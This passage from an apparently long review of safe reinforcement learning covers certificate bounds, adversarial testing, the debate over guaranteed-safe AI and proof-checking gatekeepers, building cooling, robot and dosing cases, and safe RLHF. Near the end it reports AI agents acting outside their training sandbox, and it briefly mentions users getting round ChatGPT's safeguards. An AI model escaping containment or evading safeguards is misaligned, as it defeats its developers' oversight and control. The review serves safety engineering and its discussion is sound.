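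Prashant and Easwaran fit a cautious certificate and a generous one, which give a lower and an upper bound on the violation probability. States that only the generous certificate marks as safe are the ones where the policy's safety is most uncertain. The method therefore continues training from starting states that tend to lead there. With 1,000 episodes and δ = 0.001, the results on two simulated tasks were:

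| Task | Bounds after ordinary training | After targeted training | After more ordinary training instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 11% to 41% | 9% to 18% | 20% to 45% |
| Pole on a cart | 21% to 48% | 10% to 15% | 21% to 43% |

Targeted training made the bounds much tighter, but an upper bound of 15% is still far too high for a dangerous machine. The true bounds may be even higher, because Prashant and Easwaran calculate theirs with a simplified formula that is less strict than the theorem. For 1,000 clean episodes and two parameters, the simplified formula gives 0.47%, about half of what the theorem requires.

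The guarantee also assumes that the sampled episodes represent those the policy will encounter after deployment. This assumption fails whenever the simulator omits a hazard or conditions change, although Prashant and Easwaran call it trivial. The guarantee also covers only one trained policy, so a user who wanted to apply the theorem to learning itself would have to sample 1,000 complete training runs.

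Adversarial search, the second approach, deliberately looks for failures. Another program chooses the layout, the starting position or the disturbances, and adjusts them to make the agent's cost as high as possible. Suppose one layout in 10,000 forces the robot car through a narrow gap, and the car hits a hazard in half of those cases. It then fails in one episode out of 20,000. A tester who draws layouts at random needs about 60,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. If a search has learned to produce narrow gaps half the time, it needs 11 episodes for the same chance.

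In such a search the car fails in about 25% of episodes, far more often than in normal use. To recover the normal failure rate, the tester weights each failure by how often its layout normally occurs, divided by how often the search produced it. Here the weight is (1/10,000)/(1/2) = 1/5,000, and 25% of that is the correct rate, one in 20,000. This correction, called importance sampling, works only if the tester knows how often narrow gaps occur in normal use. A search that finds no failures is also weak evidence of safety if it never tried the dangerous layouts.

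Agents can train on the difficult situations that such methods create. Prashant and Easwaran compared their method with Curriculum Adversarial Training, which disturbs an agent's inputs to make it more robust. Adversarial training reached upper bounds of 24% on Ant and 19% on the cart, slightly worse than targeted training but much better than more ordinary training.

Another way to study rare events is to reconstruct past ones. Waymo simulated fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, with its own system in place of one of the drivers. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. These tests concentrate on the deadliest situations without requiring hundreds of millions of miles of driving. But they cover only crashes that human drivers have had, and software may fail in situations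 that people handle easily.

### What a paper should report

A paper that claims an algorithm is safe should report:

- How many independent training runs it made, how many contained a violation, and the upper bound on the failure rate that follows.
- All violations from the agent's first action, including those during data collection, pre-training and tuning. Ray and colleagues recommend measuring safety over all of the agent's actual experience, not only in separate tests.
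- Every setting the researchers tried, the rule they used to choose one, and whether the final results come from new runs.
- The severity of the worst cases as well as the average. Tetteh and Fleming's average of the worst tenth of episodes is one measure. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* reports the largest violation and the share of safe episodes in the worst run.
- How much of the task the agent completed safely. SB-TRPO reports a "safe reward" that counts an episode's reward only if the episode had no violations, so an agent that stands still scores badly.
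- Comparisons with other methods designed for safety. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that any safe method should have fewer violations than unconstrained PPO, and suggests comparing it with PPO-Lagrangian, CPO, a safety filter and a rule-based controller.
- Which hazards the simulator includes, whether a filter or fallback must stay in place, and which changes in conditions the researchers tested.

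## When is a method without a guarantee worth using?

Researchers disagree about when an agent may learn without a proof that it is safe. Krasowski and colleagues would require hard guarantees during and after training wherever a failure would be disastrous, such as in autonomous driving, robots that work with people, and energy grids. Where unsafe actions do no major damage, they see high potential in methods without a guarantee.

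If a task is dangerous and nobody has a model that covers everything relevant to safety, this rule requires a guarantee that no method can provide. Applied strictly, it then forbids learning on the real system. Engineers often respond by proving a weaker guarantee. For example, they may prove that a car is "legally safe", meaning that it never causes a collision, but other drivers can still cause one.

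### Why some researchers require proof

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar demand of advanced AI in general. Aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices must pass rigorous certification, and the paper argues that AI systems capable of comparable harm should meet standards at least as strict. Its approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may establish a bound on the probability of harm instead of an absolute guarantee.

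Advocates of formal guarantees mainly argue that tests can reveal failures but cannot show that none remain. ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. Anyone who wants a system to fail will look for the inputs that testers missed. Conditions also change after a test. If people start to drive more aggressively around self-driving cars, the cars' safety record comes from conditions that no longer hold.

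Dalrymple and colleagues also cite the history of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later reduced the rate to less than 0.4% per decade. This is good evidence for the value of theory but weaker evidence for the value of proof, because structural engineers' models produce estimates, not guarantees, as Dickson notes in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. However, Dalrymple and colleagues accept safety cases that combine theory with tests, and the history of bridges supports that version of their position well.

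Critics object that such proofs rely too heavily on the world model. Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, argues that the approach only moves the problem to showing that the model matches reality. Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a formal tool to show that bugs would not make the landing software fail. The proof did not cover the landing itself, or even a short circuit in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

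Nora Ammann, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model has to be sound but not exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 is sound whether the true value is 20 or 49. The verifiers in safety filters already work this way, and it makes the modelling much easier. However, someone still has to establish that the temperature cannot reach 50. A wider range is safer but restricts the agent more, just as SafeOpt often failed to start exploring when its norm bound was too high.

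Ammann also suggests monitoring the system during use and switching to a trusted backup if the observations contradict the model. In a comment on the post, Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea but calls it pointless for anyone who believes they have a guarantee. But it is useful to someone who thinks the assumptions are probably true and wants protection in case they are not.

### Why others accept measured risk

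The alternative to a guarantee is to measure how often a method fails and decide whether that rate is acceptable. For many systems, this is the only option. Even a small language model has billions of parameters, which according to Hatfield-Dodds is far more than verification tools can usefully handle.

Tests can also expose errors that theorems don't cover. For example, SafeOpt's theorem doesn't protect against a bug in SafeOpt's code. The result of a run on a real robot depends on its code, sensors and motors and on the floor under its wheels, so a test can reveal a bug even if nobody listed correct code as an assumption.

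Measured failure rates of separate parts can sometimes support a claim that would take too long to test directly. Dalrymple and colleagues describe how engineers do this with fault trees, diagrams that show which combinations of faults cause an accident. Suppose a robot hits someone only if both its camera and its laser scanner miss the person, and each misses at most one person in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss at most one person in a million. Several thousand tests of each sensor can support this figure, while testing the pair directly would take about three million tests. But the calculation fails if the same condition, such as fog, impairs both sensors.

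### A proved filter around an unproved learner

A third group accepts that nobody can verify the learner and instead proves properties of a barrier around it. Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, calls this barrier a gatekeeper in a comment on Ammann's post. The AI system may compute its answer in any way, but it must supply a proof that the answer meets the specification. The gatekeeper checks the proof, which is much easier than finding it, and blocks any answer whose proof fails.

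Omohundro applies this to machines that make DNA. Hatfield-Dodds had objected that proving a DNA sequence harmless to people would take roughly a thousand years of progress in biology. Omohundro replies that a safety board would list the permitted sequences and the gatekeeper would block everything else, so the gatekeeper would not have to predict what a sequence does. The proof would then cover only the blocking, and the safety of the list would depend on the board's judgement.

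The safety filters that Krasowski and colleagues tested divide the work in a similar way. The filter checks the learner's actions, not how it chooses them, so the learner can be any neural network and engineers can retrain it without a new proof. The filter's model only has to describe what affects the constraint. For a robot that must not hit people, this includes braking distances but not how to pack a box.

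ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, funds work on gatekeepers for advanced AI. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, the programme set out in 2024 to show that AI could be economically useful in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. AI then advanced faster than expected, and ARIA redirected £18 million reserved for fine-tuning machine-learning models. The programme's page, *Safeguarded AI*, lists cybersecurity and microelectronics as likely first applications. Engineers design most of the environment in both fields, so a sound model is probably easier to write there than for a street or a hospital.

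### Comparing a theorem with 300 clean runs

Suppose a user has to choose between two methods for a robot. Method A has a theorem with δ = 0.01, but the user sees a 20% chance that its assumptions are false, so the chance of a violation is at most 0.208. Method B has no theorem, but it has completed 300 independent training runs without a violation under conditions comparable to the real task, which puts its failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence.

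The two figures are different kinds of number, since A's limit includes the user's degree of belief and B's is a confidence bound. A user who started out considering every failure rate equally likely would, after 300 runs without a violation, put the chance of a violation in the next run at 1/302, or 0.33%, so using 1% for B is cautious.

The user should also allow for some doubt about whether the test conditions really were comparable. If they were not, the tests give no limit, so the formula for combining doubt with δ applies again, with 0.01 as the failure rate if the tests were comparable:

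| Doubt that B's tests were comparable | Limit on the chance of a violation with B |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 6.0% |
| 20% | 20.8% |
| 40% | 40.6% |

The user's doubt about A's assumptions is 20%, so B has the lower limit as long as the user's doubt that B's tests resemble the real task is below 20%. The choice therefore depends on whether the user is more confident in A's assumptions or in this resemblance. The resemblance is often easier to judge. A user can check that the robot, the floor and the loads are the same, but cannot measure the steepest slope of a function in a region the robot must not enter.

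This does not show that B is safer. A's figure is an upper limit, so its true failure rate could be zero. B's only advantage is that it has been tested. If A had also completed 300 clean runs, the user would have at least as much reason to trust A as B.

Those tests were possible only because the testers could accept a failure. The absence of failures is evidence against a failure rate of 1% because a method that fails that often would probably have failed during the tests. Even with a failure rate of 0.1%, the chance of at least one failure would have been 26%. Nobody could responsibly run such tests on a real system where one failure might kill someone.

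Testers can reduce the stakes by using a simulator, a cheap copy of the machine or a lower speed. But each makes the tests less like the real task, which increases the doubt shown in the table.

### Criteria for a particular task

It is best to weigh the severity of a failure against the benefit lost by not learning. Suppose a learned policy would save £1,000 per run. With a 6% chance of failure, learning pays on average if a failure costs less than about £16,800. With a 20.8% chance, the limit falls to about £4,800. The comparison should also include failures of the existing controller, since keeping it may be risky too.

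Averages are a poor guide when the harm is irreversible. Later savings can cover the cost of a broken part, but they can't make up for a death. Even a small risk adds up over many runs. If each run has a 1% chance of failure, 100 independent runs have a 63% chance of at least one failure.

A good simulator can easily supply hundreds of test runs, but only for the hazards it includes. A reliable fallback limits how long a bad policy stays in control, but only if a person or automated monitor can detect the problem in time. The speed at which harm develops therefore matters as much as the fallback.

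These criteria lead to different answers for three common applications:

| | Industrial cooling | Warehouse robot | Medical dosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Usually discomfort or wasted energy | Dropped goods, or an injured person | Possibly death |
| Reversible? | Usually | Only for damage to goods | Often not |
| Simulator | Costly to build for each building | Good for the robot, worse for people | Uncertain for an individual patient |
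| Fallback | The existing controller | Stopping | A standard dose or a clinician |
| Time to intervene | Usually minutes or longer | Often less than a second | Depends on the drug |
| Cost of not learning | Higher energy use | Slower work | A poorly fitted dose |

### Industrial cooling

Cooling large buildings meets most of the criteria for learning without a guarantee. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) let an agent run the machines that chill water for air conditioning at two sites, a university campus and a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

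The agent, called BCOOLER, reads 50 measurements every five minutes and chooses 12 settings, such as water temperatures and which machines to switch on. It starts with data from the existing controller. A group of neural networks learns to predict energy use and 24 safety and comfort measurements. The engineers retrain the networks every day with the latest data, so the agent learns on the real system.

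At each step, BCOOLER considers 100,000 combinations of settings that respect fixed limits on the settings themselves. It discards any combination for which

μ + ασ > u,

where μ is the networks' average prediction for a measurement, σ is their disagreement, α is a multiplier and u is the limit. Suppose a water temperature must stay below 10 °C, the average prediction is 9.5 °C and α is 2. If the networks disagree by 0.2 °C, the total is 9.9 °C and the settings remain available. If they disagree by 0.4 °C, the total is 10.3 °C and BCOOLER rejects them.

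Of the remaining settings, BCOOLER usually picks those with low predicted energy use and little disagreement about that prediction. When it occasionally explores, it favours settings whose energy use is uncertain. Even then, uncertainty about safety always counts against an action.

Luo and colleagues thought it was impossible to guarantee that future measurements would stay within their limits. They also found it very hard to get people to put a price on violations, which a penalty would require. They settled for a rule that works if the predictions are correct, and adjusted it by hand when necessary. This was acceptable because the task allowed small violations. The building's own control system also checked every action and could change it, and operators could switch back to the ordinary controller.

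BCOOLER and the ordinary controller ran each site on alternate days so that both faced similar weather. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy on the campus and 13% less in the mixed-use building. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that this evidence comes from two field experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout. The experiments support using the method in buildings with similar protections, but they don't show how often it would fail across hundreds of sites.

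Data-centre cooling is a related but more disputed example. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) describes Google's system as a deployment of reinforcement learning, and Luo and colleagues state that BCOOLER's core algorithm is similar to the one used there. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* does not count it as a deployment of reinforcement learning without a public primary source that rules out ordinary predictive control.

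Extra protection can help even in a forgiving setting. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) cites work on an agent that first learned by imitation and then had its actions corrected before they took effect. The agent violated temperature limits far less often than agents trained with penalties in the reward, and still saved substantial power.

### Warehouse robots and medical dosing

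A warehouse robot can fail in two ways that require different methods. It may drop a parcel, which costs little, so its owner can run 300 tests and learn from the failures. It may also hit a person, and no saving in packing time would justify learning to avoid that by trial and error.

A filter can separate the two problems. Suppose the robot moves at 2 metres per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and then slows by 2 metres per second every second. It needs 1.1 seconds to stop and travels 1.2 metres in that time, 0.2 before braking and 1 while braking. A person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers about 1.8 metres in the same time. If the filter starts to brake whenever someone is within 3 metres, the robot stops before they meet.

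The proof is a few lines long, and the owner can measure the braking distance with different loads. The remaining assumptions are that the sensors detect everyone and that nobody approaches faster than the filter assumes. For someone running at 5 metres per second, the filter would need a distance of 6.7 metres. With this filter in place, a learner without a guarantee is a reasonable choice for gripping, packing and planning routes.

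Medical dosing is harder because a clinician cannot take a drug back once the patient has absorbed it. Patients also differ, so 300 runs without a failure on other people may not apply to the next patient. And a 1% bound on the failure rate is far too high if a failure means a fatal overdose.

A cap on the total dose can act as a filter. If the limit is 10 units in any six hours and the patient has received 7, the filter allows at most 3 more. Proving that the filter enforces the cap is easy, but establishing that 10 units is safe for this patient requires medical knowledge. A learner without a guarantee is worth using only if a clinician would accept every dose the filter allows. Otherwise it should learn from recorded data and suggest doses for a clinician to approve.

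Some medical treatments are easier to reverse. Fiedler and colleagues list automated deep brain stimulation, which sends electrical pulses into the brain, among the uses of SafeOpt and its variants. A device can stop sending pulses immediately, although the effects on the patient may last longer. But SafeOpt's users have generally not used the error bars from its proof, so a hospital should not assume that the theorem covers its device.

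### Training language models

When a language model breaks a safety constraint during training, the immediate result is often only a piece of text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's responses, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. Safe RLHF (Dai et al., 2023) treats this training as a CMDP, making responses as helpful as possible while keeping their harmlessness above a threshold. Safe RLHF uses a Lagrangian method, so the model can fall short of the threshold while the weight on harmlessness adjusts.

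Violating the constraint during training matters little if the responses go only to a program that scores them, because the developer can delete the text and return to an earlier version of the model. It matters more if people have to read the responses, or if the developer might release a version from the middle of training. For these reasons, *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* requires the constraint to hold throughout training.

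Its algorithm, ZO-LBPG, maximises

V_r + η Σ log(V_i − b_i),

where V_r is the expected helpfulness, V_i is the expected harmlessness on constraint i, b_i is the threshold and η is a small number. The difference V_i − b_i is the safety margin. As a margin approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, which pushes the model away from the threshold. Each constraint has a weight of η divided by its margin. With η = 0.05, the weight is 0.1 at a margin of 0.5, but 5 at a margin of 0.01. Unlike a Lagrange multiplier, this weight rises before a violation.

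The algorithm learns only from simple human judgements. In each round, people judge whether responses are acceptable, and the algorithm estimates the margins from their answers and subtracts an allowance for error. It then makes small random changes to the model's parameters, and people compare responses from the changed and unchanged versions. Their comparisons show which changes would help. Finally, the algorithm limits the size of the update so that no margin can shrink by more than half.

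The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − Tδ over T updates, every version of the model satisfies the constraints, including the randomly changed ones. It assumes that:

- The starting model satisfies every constraint with a known margin.
- A known formula relates people's answers to the underlying helpfulness and harmlessness.
- The user knows limits on how sharply these quantities can change with the parameters.
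- Near the thresholds, some change to the parameters improves all the nearly violated constraints together.
- The number of judgements is large enough to make the estimates accurate.

A developer can test the starting model before training, but limits on how sharply harmlessness can change are as hard to establish as SafeOpt's Lipschitz constant.

One experiment trained eight added parameters of a language model with three billion parameters, in three runs of 300 updates. Another program simulated the human judgements. The comparison method adjusts its weight on harmlessness in the Lagrangian way:

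| | ZO-LBPG | Lagrangian-type method |
|---|---|---|
| Versions with an estimated violation | 0% | 43.5% |
| Smallest estimated margin | 0.025 | −0.51 |
| Helpfulness at the end (2.39 at the start) | 2.74 | 2.94 |
| Helpfulness of the safe versions only | 2.74 | 2.86 |

The results favour ZO-LBPG on safety, but the theorem gives no safety guarantee for these runs. They used δ = 0.1 for each of 300 updates, so the lower bound on the overall probability of safety is 1 − 300 × 0.1 = −29. Reducing δ to about 0.00017 would limit the overall failure probability to 5% and make the error allowance only about 1.6 times as large.

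The accuracy of the estimates is a bigger problem. With one constraint and η = 0.05, the theorem requires an error allowance of at most about 0.0005 on the margin. The experiment estimated harmlessness from 1,024 responses with a standard error of about 0.05, and used an allowance of about 0.14, almost three times the standard error. Errors shrink with the square root of the number of responses, so meeting the requirement would take more than 70 million responses per update. The experiment also used measurements of the model, plus a safety factor, to set limits on how sharply harmlessness can change, which the theorem does not justify.

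For now, ZO-LBPG is another method whose practical version is supported only by experiments, and three clean runs are weak evidence. At the experiment's settings, each run also needed about 157 million individual judgements, which is feasible only with simulated judges.

A developer whose model only writes text for an automatic scorer has little reason to accept a less helpful model in exchange for fewer violations during training. The Lagrangian-type method produced more helpful models, even among the versions that met the constraint, and the developer can test these versions and keep a safe one. An agent that runs programs or uses websites during training is different, because its violations can have effects that deleting the model does not undo.

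Developers usually contain such an agent in a sandbox, a restricted computing environment meant to keep it from affecting other systems. A sandbox limits the harm from failures only if it works, so relying on one means assuming that the agent can't act outside it. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that OpenAI paused training in September 2026 after agents acted outside their sandbox. Developers who rely on a sandbox to justify training without a guarantee therefore have to test the sandbox and have a way to stop the agent that still works if the sandbox fails.
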